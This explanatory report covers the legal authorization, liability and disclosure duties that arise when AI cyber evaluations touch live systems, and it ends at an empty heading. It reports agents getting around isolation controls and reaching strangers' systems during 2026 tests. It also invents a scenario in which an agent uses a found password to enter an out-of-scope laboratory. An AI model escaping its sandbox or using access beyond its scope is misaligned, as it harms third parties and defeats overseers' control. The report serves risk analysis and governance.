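# Legal authorization and disclosure duties when AI cyber assessments touch real systems

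## How an AI cyber assessment comes to touch a real system

An AI cyber assessment tests what an AI model can do in hacking tasks, such as finding weaknesses in software or breaking into a network. AI developers test their own models, usually before release, and contractors, government institutes and independent researchers also run assessments. The system tested is often an AI agent, a model that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal without a human directing each one. Most assessments stay on computers that the evaluator (whoever runs the test) set up for the purpose.

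Some AI cyber assessments reach systems in real use by design, by discovery or by accident. In the first case, the owner of a live system agrees to let an agent attack it, and the legal question is who agreed and to what. In the second, a model examines real software on the evaluator's own machines and finds a flaw that also affects other users of that software, which raises the question of whom the evaluator must tell. In the third, an agent enters a stranger's system because it left the test environment or was never confined there, and the question is who is responsible for any damage.

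These questions became urgent in 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all reported that models had hacked real organisations during testing (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). Routine testing also began to uncover unknown flaws in widely used software, because models had become good enough to find them.

### Flaws, permission and scope

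A vulnerability is a flaw in software or in a system that an attacker could use. An exploit is the code or procedure that makes use of it. Having one does not guarantee having the other, and some tests measure only the step between them: ExploitBench, which appears in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), hands the model a vulnerability and measures whether it can build a complete exploit. (NIST is the US standards agency.)

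A zero-day is a vulnerability that the people who could fix it do not yet know about. Those people are the vendor of a commercial product or the maintainer of an open-source project. Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds the flaw tells the vendor or maintainer privately and publishes later, usually after a set time.

Authorization is permission to access a system, given by someone entitled to give it. Its scope is the systems, methods and times that the permission covers. People who run assessments use the word more loosely. OpenAI's *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026) uses a tester's "intended authorization boundary" to mean the simulated networks that the tester allowed its agents to attack. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026) addresses executives who authorise such testing inside their own organisation. In both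 cases an evaluator is giving permission to its own agents or staff, which doesn't give anyone the right to enter a computer that belongs to someone else.

### Why the tests have become more realistic

Developers test because their own safety policies depend on the results. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, reports that every member of this industry body, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, has a published framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. It also reports that most of these frameworks set thresholds at which a model needs further testing or stronger safeguards. Two common thresholds are whether the model significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and whether it can carry out an attack from start to finish alone. Nearly every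 company also treats the discovery of zero-days as a marker. OpenAI's "critical" level covers a model that can find and build working zero-day exploits in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It is hard to see how anyone could test for that using only invented software with planted flaws.

*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the think tank RAND, found that publicly available models had already made complex offensive tasks accessible to anyone who could install Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

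Governments want to know the same things without relying on the companies' word. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own tests of frontier models, and argued in 2024 that state evaluators can bring national-security expertise to the work. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is now called CAISSI. Its job includes making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattack, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the White House settled the details of voluntary tests of the most advanced American models' hacking abilities in August 2026.

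Most of this testing uses targets built for the purpose. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the evaluator gives the model a fictional scenario and hides secret information, the "flag", on another machine, which the model has to break into to retrieve it. A cyber range is a larger version that simulates a real organisation's network. The agent usually works inside a sandbox, which AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes as an isolated environment for testing and monitoring AI behaviour.

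Staged targets are becoming less useful as tests. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (Axios, 2026) cites a warning from Stanford that models now exhaust within months tests that were expected to last for years. If a test reuses published vulnerabilities, a model may have read the solution during training, so its success may reflect recall as well as skill. Few researchers outside the companies have access to a reproducible range with several machines. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) set out to provide one in *AgentCyberRange*.

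Evaluators have made their tests more realistic by using real software instead of invented software and, in some cases, connecting the tests to the internet. Irregular, a contractor that tests models for several large developers, writes in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that controlled internet access is "at times critical" because real attackers use the internet too. Evaluators also often switch off the filters that normally stop a model from helping with an attack, to measure the most the underlying model can do. Together, these choices can put a highly capable model on the public internet without its usual restraints.

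It is less clear than Irregular suggests how much of that openness the measurement needs. AISI gave agents live internet access in one evaluation so they could download tools as an attacker would, but it already closely restricted network access in its others. After an incident in the live-access evaluation, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it could resume most evaluation activity by October, under tighter controls. Open access may still make tests more realistic, but AISI evidently does most of its work without it.

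### By design: a live target whose owner agreed

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes the clearest case of a planned test on a live system. AI agents and ten human professionals looked for vulnerabilities in a large research university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines in daily use. The researchers used a live system because staged tests leave out much of what real intruders rely on, such as stolen passwords and badly configured systems. The best agent, the researchers' own ARTEMIS, found nine valid vulnerabilities and ranked above nine of the ten humans overall.

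The permitted scope was limited to twelve sections of the network, and each human participant received an account with student-level access. The university's vulnerability disclosure policy, which sets out how people may look for flaws and report them, prohibited excessively disruptive or destructive actions. It also offered a safe harbor, a promise to protect researchers who keep to stated conditions. A member of the research team watched the agents at all times and could stop them, while someone from the university's IT department watched the network. No agent went out of scope, and the researchers then worked with IT staff to patch the flaws the participants found.

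That record is good but narrow. The agents ran on 2025 models, which are far behind those of late 2026, and a person watched every step. Irregular, by contrast, describes pre-release testing as at least thousands of simulations, typically with results due in 48 to 72 hours. Consent also doesn't remove all risk, even when everyone follows the rules. Lin and colleagues point out that scanning a large network, an ordinary first step, can slow or disable services used by people who have not agreed to the test. Those running a live test therefore need to establish whether the person who signed could authorize testing on every system in scope, and what happens to bystanders.

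### By discovery: a real flaw on the evaluator's own machines

An evaluator can get much of the realism of a live target without entering anyone else's system. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes tests built on physical phones, routers, databases and widely used software, all running on equipment set up for the evaluation. Irregular plants no flaws in the up-to-date systems and does not tell the model where to look. It sets a goal, such as reading a protected file, and hides a marker that the model can recover only by achieving that goal.

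The phone on the bench is there to be attacked, so no outside owner's consent is missing. But when the model finds a flaw in a current phone or a common software library, other people's phones and servers have the same flaw, so the evaluator now knows how to break into systems it has never touched. Early runs of FrontierCyber found previously unknown vulnerabilities in several real systems, and Irregular says these are being disclosed to the vendors.

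When a tester discloses a flaw, part of an expensive test loses its value. Once the flaw is public, a challenge that measured whether a model could discover it measures only whether the model can exploit a known weakness. Irregular handles this by dating each version of the benchmark and comparing models only on the same version at the same time. Evaluators still have an incentive to withhold findings, which is one reason to ask whether disclosure should depend on their goodwill.

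### By accident: an agent where nobody meant it to be

News reports often describe every unplanned intrusion as an "escape". The 2026 cases had at least three different causes:

- An agent can break out. In OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company says that its models got around controls meant to isolate them.
- Someone can leave a connection open by mistake. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes models that had internet access through a misconfiguration, although their instructions said they had none.
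- The evaluator can grant internet access on purpose and misjudge what the agent will do with it. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that its own case involved no escape from a sandbox, for this reason.

These differences affect how fault is judged. If the model broke out of its isolation, the argument will be about whether the isolation was good enough for that model. If a connection was open, it will be about who should have checked it. If the evaluator gave the model access deliberately, it will be about whether that decision was reasonable when it was made. AISI acknowledges that it had judged the risk of deliberate access acceptable with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

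The agent's instructions also matter. According to OpenAI, the prompt in the AISI test listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but gave no explicit rules for using the open internet. A human tester would probably have assumed that strangers' systems were off limits. Evaluators now have to consider whether relying on an agent to assume the same counts as reasonable care.

### Who controls what

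In an invented example, a developer finishes a new model and hires a contractor to test it. The contractor finds a hospital that wants its appointment system tested, and they agree on a weekend for the attack. A government institute contributes a scenario and asks the developer to switch off the model's filters. The hospital rents its servers from a cloud host, and its appointment system relies on an open-source program that two volunteers maintain. On Saturday the model, running as an agent, finds a previously unknown flaw in that program, uses it to enter the appointment system and opens some patients' records. Among the records it finds a password for an outside laboratory's billing system and uses it to enter that system too.

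| Party | What it controls | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model, its filters, and who gets access for testing | Agrees to switch the filters off |
| Contractor | The test environment, the agent's instructions, the network connection and the logs | Could have blocked the route to the laboratory |
| State institute | The design of its own tests, and what it asks of the developer | Asks for the filters to come off |
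| System owner | Who may enter its own systems | The hospital said yes; no one asked the laboratory |
| Cloud host | The underlying machines, and the terms on which customers may run attacks on them | May have rules that the hospital's consent does not override |
| Vendor or maintainer | The repair, and when users receive it | Two volunteers now have a serious flaw to fix |
| People whose data is held | Very little, beyond any rights the law gives them | The patients may never learn of the test unless someone tells them |

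All three legal questions arise in one weekend. The hospital's permission covers the appointment system if the cloud host's terms allow the test, but it cannot cover the laboratory. The volunteers need to hear about the flaw in their program before others do, because every other user is exposed to it. The laboratory will want to know whom to hold responsible. The candidates include a developer that never touched the laboratory's network, a contractor that gave the agent its connection, and a public body that asked for the filters to be removed.

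When control is split this way, it can fail without anyone deciding to take a risk. Anthropic attributes the open connection in its case to a misunderstanding with its contractor, Irregular, and says neither company knew the machines could reach the internet. Irregular's logs were a weak backup safeguard because nearly everything logged in a hacking test looks like an attack. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run.

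## Hacking laws and the meaning of authorization before AI agents

Legislators wrote the main hacking laws with human intruders in mind. Before those laws, prosecutors had to charge computer misuse as a property crime, which fitted badly because someone who copies a file leaves the owner still holding it. Florida passed the first state hacking statute in 1978, Congress followed in 1984 and broadened its law considerably in 1986, and by 1999 all fifty states had one (Kerr, 2003, *Cybercrime's Scope*). No two of these statutes are identical, but they all prohibit access "without authorization" or some close variant of it. A paid security test and a criminal intrusion can consist of the same commands, so permission is the main way to tell them apart.

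### What the CFAA prohibits

The federal statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), 18 U.S.C. § 1030. The two offences that matter most to security testers are obtaining information, under subsection (a)(2), and causing damage, under subsection (a)(5).

In their general form, both offences concern a "protected computer". The term covers any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication, regardless of its security, including one abroad if its use affects American commerce. Writing for the Supreme Court in *Van Buren v. United States*, Barrett (2021) said that the information offence now covers, at a minimum, all information on all computers that connect to the internet. A tester who enters a stranger's server therefore gains nothing by arguing that it was obscure or badly secured.

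Access can be unlawful because it is "without authorization" or because it "exceeds authorized access". Congress did not define the first term, so the courts have had to work out what it means. It defined the second as using permitted access to a computer to obtain or alter information that the person is "not entitled so to obtain or alter". The information offence, (a)(2), covers both kinds of access, but two of the three damage offences, (a)(5)(B) and (C), cover only access without authorization. A tester with a valid account who opens a forbidden folder and carelessly breaks something there could therefore face a charge under the information offence but, on the wording, not under those two damage offences.

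| Offence | What the person does | Mental state | Maximum prison term, first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Accesses a computer without authorization, or exceeds authorized access, and obtains information | Intent as to the access | 1 year; 5 years in aggravated cases |
| (a)(5)(A) | Sends a program, code or command that causes damage without authorization | Knowledge as to the sending, intent as to the damage | 1 year; 10 years if a listed harm results |
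| (a)(5)(B) | Accesses without authorization and causes damage | Intent as to the access, recklessness as to the damage | 1 year; 5 years if a listed harm results |
| (a)(5)(C) | Accesses without authorization and causes damage and loss | Intent as to the access, none stated for the damage | 1 year |

(Longer terms apply under (a)(5)(A) if the offender knowingly or recklessly causes serious injury or death.)

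The U.S. Code defines "damage" to include corrupting data or software and making a system or its contents unavailable. Deleting a log or making a booking page unreachable for an hour would qualify. Reading a file without changing it probably would not, so (a)(2) is important because it requires neither damage nor valuable information. The aggravated form applies if the person acted for commercial advantage or private gain, acted to further another crime or civil wrong, or obtained information worth more than $5,000. The commercial advantage ground could be a problem for a company that tests for profit.

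"Loss" means a victim's reasonable costs, including those of responding to the offence, assessing the damage and restoring the system, as well as revenue lost while service was down. The listed harms that raise the penalties are at least $5,000 of loss in a year, interference with someone's medical care, physical injury, a threat to public health or safety, damage to certain government computers, and damage to ten or more protected computers in a year. A test that accidentally reaches a hospital's systems could meet the medical ground even if the loss is small, because potential interference with one patient's care is enough.

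Subsection (f) exempts lawfully authorized investigative, protective or intelligence activity by an American law enforcement or intelligence agency. A government evaluator does not obviously qualify. The US centre that tests AI models is part of NIST, a standards agency, and AISI belongs to another country's government. Both would seem to need the owner's permission to test a live target, just as a private company does.

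Anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation can also sue under subsection (g) for compensation and a court order, provided the conduct involved one of the listed harms other than damage to ten or more computers. Most companies would rely on the $5,000 loss, and a claimant who relies on that alone can recover only economic damages. The claimant must sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage. Because the claim requires a violation, the claimant must prove the same mental state as a prosecutor would, though to a lower standard of proof. Claimants cannot sue under this subsection for the negligent design or manufacture of software.

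The scope of "loss" is somewhat uncertain. Suppose a company pays investigators $50,000 and learns that the intruder read a few files and changed nothing. The statutory definition expressly includes the cost of responding and of assessing damage, but Barrett wrote that the definitions of damage and loss focus on "technological harms" such as corrupted files. A defendant would cite that passage. The company still seems to have the better argument, because Barrett was explaining why the definitions fit badly with employees who misuse information they may lawfully see, and here an outsider broke in.

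### Intent to enter and intent to harm

*United States v. Morris* (2d Cir. 1991), an early and still influential appeal under the CFAA, arose from something close to a security test. Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, wanted to demonstrate how weak security was on the early internet. In November 1988 he released a worm, a self-copying program. He designed it to use little computing time and to limit repeat copies on the same machine, but he misjudged how often machines would receive it again. Computers at universities, military sites and medical research facilities crashed or froze. Morris and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for stopping the worm, but the clogged network delivered them too late. The clean-up cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

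Morris argued that the government had to prove he intended to cause harm as well as to get in. The court disagreed, mainly because Congress had changed the law's wording. The 1984 law put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage, while the 1986 law put "intentionally" only before the access. The judges concluded that Congress had dropped the second requirement on purpose, and upheld the conviction. The sentence was three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

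Morris also argued that he had at most exceeded his permission, because he had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley. The court rejected this argument too. His permission to use some computers on a network did not extend to others where he had no account, and he had gained access through ordinary network programs that were not meant for that purpose.

Congress has since replaced the wording under which the jury convicted Morris. Deliberate damage is now a separate offence, (a)(5)(A), but (B) and, more clearly, (C) still make a person liable for damage they did not intend. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) cites the case when discussing software that acts on its own, and notes that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion. But Morris built the worm to enter machines where he had no account, so nobody had to infer an intention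 to enter from the program's behaviour.

The judgment also reports that in 1986 the Senate Judiciary Committee wanted to replace "knowingly" with "intentionally" to exclude "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access and protect people who stumble into someone else's files. Although the word did not help Morris over the damage he caused, it gives considerable protection to someone who accesses a system by honest mistake.

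### Whose permission counts, and what closes the gate

Morris had nobody's permission for most of the machines. Cases are harder when one party consents and another objects. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), Power, a rival social network, had the consent of Facebook users to reach their accounts. Facebook told Power to stop, but it carried on. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the users' consent was no longer enough. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) quotes the court's reasoning that Power needed authorization both from the users, who controlled their data and personal pages, and from Facebook, which stored the data on its servers.

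For security testing the decision is a warning about layered ownership. If a hospital rents its servers and the cloud host has told the tester to keep out, the hospital's letter may not be a complete answer. The decision does not go so far as to require two permissions in every case. Power had received an express refusal, and the opinion also accepted that breaking a website's terms of use, without more, does not establish liability under the CFAA. (Whether a company whose AI agent logs in for a customer is itself the one "accessing" the site is a further question, which the Ninth Circuit took up in August 2026 in *Amazon v. Perplexity*.)

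Van Buren's case concerned the other half of the statute, exceeding authorized access. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, searched a licence-plate database in return for money. His password was valid and his job entitled him to look up plates, but department policy allowed searches only for law enforcement. The government argued that he exceeded authorized access by breaking the policy, but the Supreme Court reversed his conviction.

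Barrett's argument depended on the word "so" in "not entitled so to obtain". The government read it as including any limit on the circumstances in which a person may look at information, wherever that limit appears. On that reading, an employee could lawfully open a folder in the morning to prepare for a meeting and commit a crime by opening it in the afternoon to help write a job application. Barrett read "so" as referring only to the manner of obtaining already described in the statute, which is using a computer one has permission to access. On her reading, opening the folder is an offence if it is off limits to the employee, but the reason for opening it doesn't matter if the employee is allowed into it. She called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry" and applied it to both halves of the statute. A person either can or cannot access a system, and either can or cannot access a given area within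 it. She added that the government's reading would make criminals of millions of people who read the news on a work computer.

A password is plainly a gate, but the Court left open whether a contract or a written policy can also be one. *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* describes lingering uncertainty about cease-and-desist letters in particular, the kind of refusal that led to the ruling against Power.

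The CFAA therefore fits oddly with the way testers define scope, because limits on systems translate well into gates but limits on methods and hours do not. If a tester's password still works on Monday but the client's permission ran out on Sunday night, a prosecutor would say that authorization had ended. The defence would say that the gate was still up and that the deadline was a contract term. Both arguments are reasonable. A breach of the rules on method looks even more like a contract matter, at least until it causes damage. It could then fall under (a)(5)(A), which concerns damage "without authorization", because a client who allowed a gentle scan has not authorized a crash.

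Some computers can be accessed without anyone's permission. In the Ninth Circuit's *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corp.* (2022), an analytics company had used automated software to copy profiles that LinkedIn members had made public. LinkedIn set up technical blocks and sent a letter demanding that hiQ stop. hiQ sued first and won an order preserving its access while the case continued. The appeals court looked to a 1984 House report that compared the offence to "breaking and entering", a comparison that makes little sense for a page anyone with a browser can read. The court sorted computers into those open to the public, where nobody needs permission, those that require permission the visitor has, and those that require permission the visitor lacks. Only the last group raises a problem under the CFAA, and the court put public profiles in the first.

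LinkedIn's letter counted for much less than Facebook's had because Power was going behind a login and hiQ was not. But the judges were deciding whether to keep a temporary order in place, and they found only that hiQ had raised "serious questions" about the CFAA. The ruling also helps testers less than it first appears to, because it concerned reading what a server shows everyone, whereas using a flaw to get data the server was not meant to show is close to what Morris did.

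### The Computer Misuse Act

The UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes knowledge an express element of the offence, whereas American courts had to infer from the word "intentionally" how much a defendant must know. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows this at the time. The maximum sentence is two years.

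In other respects, section 1 is wider than its American counterpart. The person does not have to obtain any information or even gain access. Trying a password on a machine they know is off limits completes the offence, even if the password fails. The intent does not have to be directed at any particular computer either, so someone who runs a program against whatever it finds cannot argue in their defence that they had no specific victim in mind.

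Section 3, which deals with harm, applies to a person who does an unauthorised act in relation to a computer, knowing it to be unauthorised, and either intends to impair the computer's operation, hinder access to data or make data unreliable, or is reckless about doing so. Temporary impairment is enough, and the maximum sentence is ten years' imprisonment. Section 3ZA, added in 2015, carries up to life imprisonment for the worst cases of serious damage to human welfare or national security. Nothing in the Act matches (a)(5)(C), so a person who knowingly enters without permission and then causes damage, without intending it or being reckless about it, has committed only the section 1 offence.

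Section 3A worries people who build tools. It covers "articles", which include programs and data, and so would include an exploit. Making or supplying one is an offence if the person intends it to be used in an offence under the Act. Supplying one is also an offence if the person merely believes it is likely to be used that way. A tester who writes an exploit for a job with the owner's consent is safe, because the access it enables is authorised and no offence is intended or expected. Someone who publishes the same exploit is at greater risk, because it would be difficult to deny believing that a stranger might misuse it. The Act does not define "likely", and it has no separate exemption for security work.

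Under section 17, access to a program or data is unauthorised if the person is not entitled to control access "of the kind in question" and has no consent from anyone who is. Consent to one kind of access does not cover another, so someone permitted to read a database may still be unauthorised to alter it. For acts covered by section 3, consent must instead come from a person who is responsible for the computer and entitled to decide whether the act may be done.

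Different people can meet the two tests. A hospital that rents its servers may well control access to its patient records, while the cloud host is responsible for the hardware that stores them. A tester who wants to read records could then rely on the hospital's consent, but one who wants to see whether the server fails under load would be wise to ask the host as well. As worded, section 17 requires consent from only one entitled person, even when two people are entitled, which is more generous than *Power Ventures*. The argument in a British court would be about whether the person who consented was entitled to do so.

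As in the United States, the state has no general exemption. Section 10 preserves powers that other legislation gives, such as powers of search. A public body that tests AI models would need such a power or consent.

### The European texts

The Budapest Convention, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty to which the United States and the United Kingdom belong, requires its parties to criminalise intentional access to a computer system "without right". Directive 2013/40, which sets minimum rules for EU member states, uses the same phrase and defines it as conduct that the owner or another right holder of the system has not authorised, or that national law does not permit. The words "another right holder" could lead to the same disputes as *Power Ventures* and section 17 over whether a system's owner or its users can authorise access.

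The Directive requires states to punish illegal access only where the intruder infringes a security measure, and only in cases that are not minor. The Convention lets its parties add a security-measure condition. Accessing a stranger's unsecured server may therefore not be a crime in some countries, though in Britain it would be a section 1 offence if the person knew the access was unauthorised. Because the Directive sets only a minimum, member states can go further, and a tester working across borders has to check each country's law.

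Both texts mention testing explicitly. Article 6 of the Convention covers hacking tools, but its second paragraph excludes those made or held for purposes other than committing an offence, such as "authorised testing or protection of a computer system". This is much clearer than anything in section 3A. The Directive's preamble goes further on the mental element, stating that there should be no criminal liability where a person lacks criminal intent, for instance because they did not know that access was unauthorised or because a company had assigned them to test its security. A preamble guides interpretation and does not bind as an article does, but this is the closest any of these texts comes to a plain statement that a hired tester is not a criminal. None of this protects a researcher who tests a live system without being asked. Prosecutors' policies on such researchers developed later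 and separately.

### A mistyped address

Suppose a company hires a human tester to attack one of its servers. The tester accidentally swaps two digits in the address, reaches a stranger's machine, finds a weakness and gets in, still believing the machine is the client's.

The access is unauthorised in both countries, because the client could not give permission for a computer it does not control. The tester's good faith doesn't change that, but it does affect whether the tester is guilty. In Britain, the tester commits no section 1 offence, however careless the typing, because the tester did not know that the access was unauthorised. In the United States, the tester did intend to access a computer, so guilt depends on whether "intentionally" also applies to the lack of authorization. The Senate report that the Second Circuit relied on in Morris's case strongly suggests that it does, since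 Congress wanted to reach people with a clear intent to enter files belonging to another without proper authorization. The court was using the report to decide a different question, so this is not a holding, but it would be strange to convict someone for the kind of mistake that the drafters set out to exclude.

If the server crashes during the test, the answer in Britain stays the same, because section 3 also requires knowledge that the act is unauthorised, and recklessness about the crash cannot replace that knowledge. In the United States, (a)(5)(B) and (C) both require intentional access without authorization, so the mistake that defeats a charge under (a)(2) should defeat charges under them as well. The result under (a)(5)(A) is less clear because that provision does not depend on access. If the client had asked for a crash, the tester intended the damage and was wrong only about whose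 server it would affect. "Intentionally" most naturally covers the whole phrase "causes damage without authorization", in which case the tester would not be liable under the provision, but a prosecutor could contest that reading.

The tester then sees another company's name on the screen, realises what has happened, and decides to look around for a few minutes before reporting it. From that point, the mistake no longer protects the tester. The British section 1 offence applies when a person causes a computer to perform a function, so the next command, given with knowledge, is a new offence. Under the American (a)(2), continuing to open files is now intentional access without authorization, and it obtains information. Wanting to help the other company is not a defence, just as Morris's wish to expose bad security was not. If a later command brings the server down through no particular fault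 of the tester, an American tester may also have committed the damage offence in (a)(5)(C), while a British tester has still committed only the section 1 offence.

A tester who notices that something looks wrong and deliberately avoids checking is in a worse position than one who never noticed. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) cites the American doctrine of wilful blindness, under which a court can treat someone who consciously avoids confirming a fact as having known it. It also matters what the tester is mistaken about. A tester who wrongly believes that the server belongs to the client, or that the manager who signed had the power to consent, is mistaken about permission. But someone who thinks the law lets well-meaning researchers into any badly protected server has misunderstood the law, and still knows that the owner never agreed.

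The stranger whose server crashed is left with a bill. If the tester never realised the mistake, a civil claim under the CFAA would probably fail along with the prosecution, because subsection (g) requires a violation of the statute. The stranger would have to sue for negligence instead, which depends on whether a careful tester would have checked the address.

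## Written permission for live tests

In penetration testing, a client pays someone to break into its systems and report how they did it. Doing this without consent is a crime, so the two sides put the consent in writing. A contract covers the job and who bears the cost if something breaks. The rules of engagement specify what the testers may do, to which systems and when. Professional testers work from a list of permitted targets, and a careful tester checks each address against it. They also carry a short authorization letter to show to anyone who catches them at work.

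### What the documents fix

NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) includes a template for rules of engagement. GSA's *Highly Adaptive Cybersecurity Services (HACS)*, which covers federal purchases of security testing, still lists the guide among its references.

The rules list every target by its network address and add an "exclude list" of systems that the testers must leave alone. A company might exclude its payroll database because an interruption would cost too much. Scarfone and colleagues prefer the list to include each system's name as well as its address, which gives a tester some chance of noticing a mistyped digit. The rules should describe methods in similar detail. If the testers may crack passwords, for instance, the rules should state how they will get the password files.

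The rules also set the testing hours, often in the evening for a system that people use during the day. *Van Buren* left doubt about how the law treats access after permission expires, and a client can remove much of that doubt by disabling the test account when the testing hours end.

Testers declare the IP addresses they will work from so that the client's administrators can tell the test from a real attack. In a covert test, the security staff don't know about the test, so someone who does has to stop them from reporting it to outsiders as a breach. The rules also cover how testers store, send and destroy what they collect, because their notes would be very useful to a criminal.

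The rules name emergency contacts on both sides and give the conditions for halting the test. They should also state what the testers do if they damage something or find a real intruder, and who may allow the test to resume. The leader of the test team and a senior manager at the client sign the rules. Their signatures are good evidence that both understood the limits, but not that the client controlled everything on the list.

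### The Coalfire arrests

In 2019 IT staff at the Iowa Judicial Branch, which runs the state's courts, hired the security company Coalfire to test court computer systems and buildings. Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn tested the buildings. *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026) says that the job covered five sites and that the client specifically asked for covert entry after hours. After midnight on 11 September, they set off an alarm inside the Dallas County Courthouse and stayed until officers came.

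De Mercurio and Wynn had the right kind of letter, one that named state employees who could vouch for them and gave mobile numbers. KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020) reports that the letter included these details and that deputies called some of the people listed and seemed satisfied. The two men recall the deputies telling them they were free to go. The county sheriff, Chad Leonard, then arrived and arrested them.

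Leonard insisted that only he could authorize such a test, according to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026). OODA Loop quotes him as saying that "the state had no authority to authorize a break-in of this building", which belonged to the county's taxpayers. The testers were also not supposed to force doors, and KrebsOnSecurity reports that he treated their use of a tool on the front door as a breach of that limit.

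The client, the state court administration, said it had hired Coalfire to test electronic access to court records, not "forced entry into a building", although the Associated Press (2019) found that the contract seemed to include plans for break-ins at the courthouses. That October, after an investigation, an outside law firm reported that the contract was ambiguous. It found no deception, and thought the greatest problem was that neither the court administrators nor Coalfire had considered the counties, which provide courthouse security. According to the Associated Press account of the report, the Judicial Branch appeared to have authority over security in the courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers, but it was unclear whether that authority extended to the rest of the building. Testers entering at night would have to pass through the rest of the building to reach those rooms.

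The sheriff accused the two men of burglary and possession of burglary tools, and a magistrate set bail at $100,000. By late October the charge was down to criminal trespass, which Cityview's *Charges Significantly Reduced in Dallas County Courthouse Incident* (2019) likens to a traffic ticket. Prosecutors dropped that charge too on 30 January 2020, in a joint statement with Coalfire. Techdirt's *Criminal Charges Finally Dropped Against Security Researchers* (2020) describes the statement. The men sued the county and Leonard, and settled on 21 January 2026 for $600,000. In *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (2026), their lawyer, Diaz, complains that the Judicial Branch, for which they were working, was immune from suit.

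Neither the dropped charges nor the settlement decided whether state officials could consent to a night-time entry into a county building. De Mercurio and Wynn say the settlement confirms that their work was authorized. It vindicates them in a practical sense, but it only exchanged money for the end of their claim.

A better letter would probably not have helped, because Leonard objected mainly to who had issued it. The testers also needed the county's consent. Diaz explains that the client wanted the test kept from law enforcement so that the results would be meaningful, but the test could be secret without being hidden from every senior official. Scarfone and colleagues define covert testing as testing done without the IT staff's knowledge but with upper management's full approval. When two bodies manage a site, someone senior in each needs to know about the test. The chief justice went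 further by banning testers from entering after hours and ordering court administrators to consult local officials about future tests and have a lawyer review every contract.

### Cloud hosts, suppliers and other people's data

Control of computer systems can be split in the same way. If some of the client's systems are on another company's network, or share a machine with another company's systems, Scarfone and colleagues advise that the other owner usually has to consent in writing too. A cloud host with many customers would struggle to negotiate every test, so large hosts publish standing rules instead.

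Microsoft stopped requiring advance approval for tests on its Azure cloud in June 2017. Customers may test the machines and applications they run there. An outside tester may do so with the customer's explicit written authorization, which Microsoft does not grant on the customer's behalf, and must also follow Microsoft's rules.

Those rules prohibit some things even if the customer permits them. Microsoft forbids flooding a service with traffic to see whether it fails, and sends people who need such a test to approved simulation companies. It also forbids touching other customers' systems or data. Testers may not use passwords that aren't their own, including ones that have leaked publicly. In the invented hospital test from the first section, the agent would break the password rule by using the laboratory's billing password, and on a strict reading by retrieving it. Anyone who reaches data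 by accident must stop, tell Microsoft and delete it. Microsoft also reserves the right to interrupt a valid test.

Microsoft's testing rules encourage customers to try to break out of some of the shared containers that separate one customer's code from another's, as long as they stop and report the breakout once they succeed. A human tester would probably treat the breakout as the end of the job, but an agent whose goal is outside the container needs an instruction to stop there.

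The rules also apply to the systems a test runs from. An evaluator that runs its agents on Azure must follow them even if the target is a server in the hospital's basement.

Other hosts have different rules. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets customers test resources in their own accounts without approval, but not its underlying services. It asks for at least 14 business days' notice of some heavy-traffic tests and allows no customer penetration tests of one product, Connect Customer. Azure in China requires approval and seven days' notice, although the page with this rule also still includes a statement that customers need no approval. A tester has to check the rule for each service and region and should record it in the written scope.

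A web address also may not show who owns the system behind it. Microsoft tells participants in its bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, to look up who owns each IP address before testing it, because other companies host some of the sites under Microsoft's domain names and have not agreed to the tests.

People whose records are in a client's database haven't agreed to the test. A hospital can let a tester into its appointment system, but signing the permission does not waive its patients' privacy rights. Scarfone and colleagues recommend that lawyers deal with this before the test. As a simple precaution, the hospital can plant a false patient record so the tester can prove access without reading a real one.

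### Consent in the ARTEMIS study

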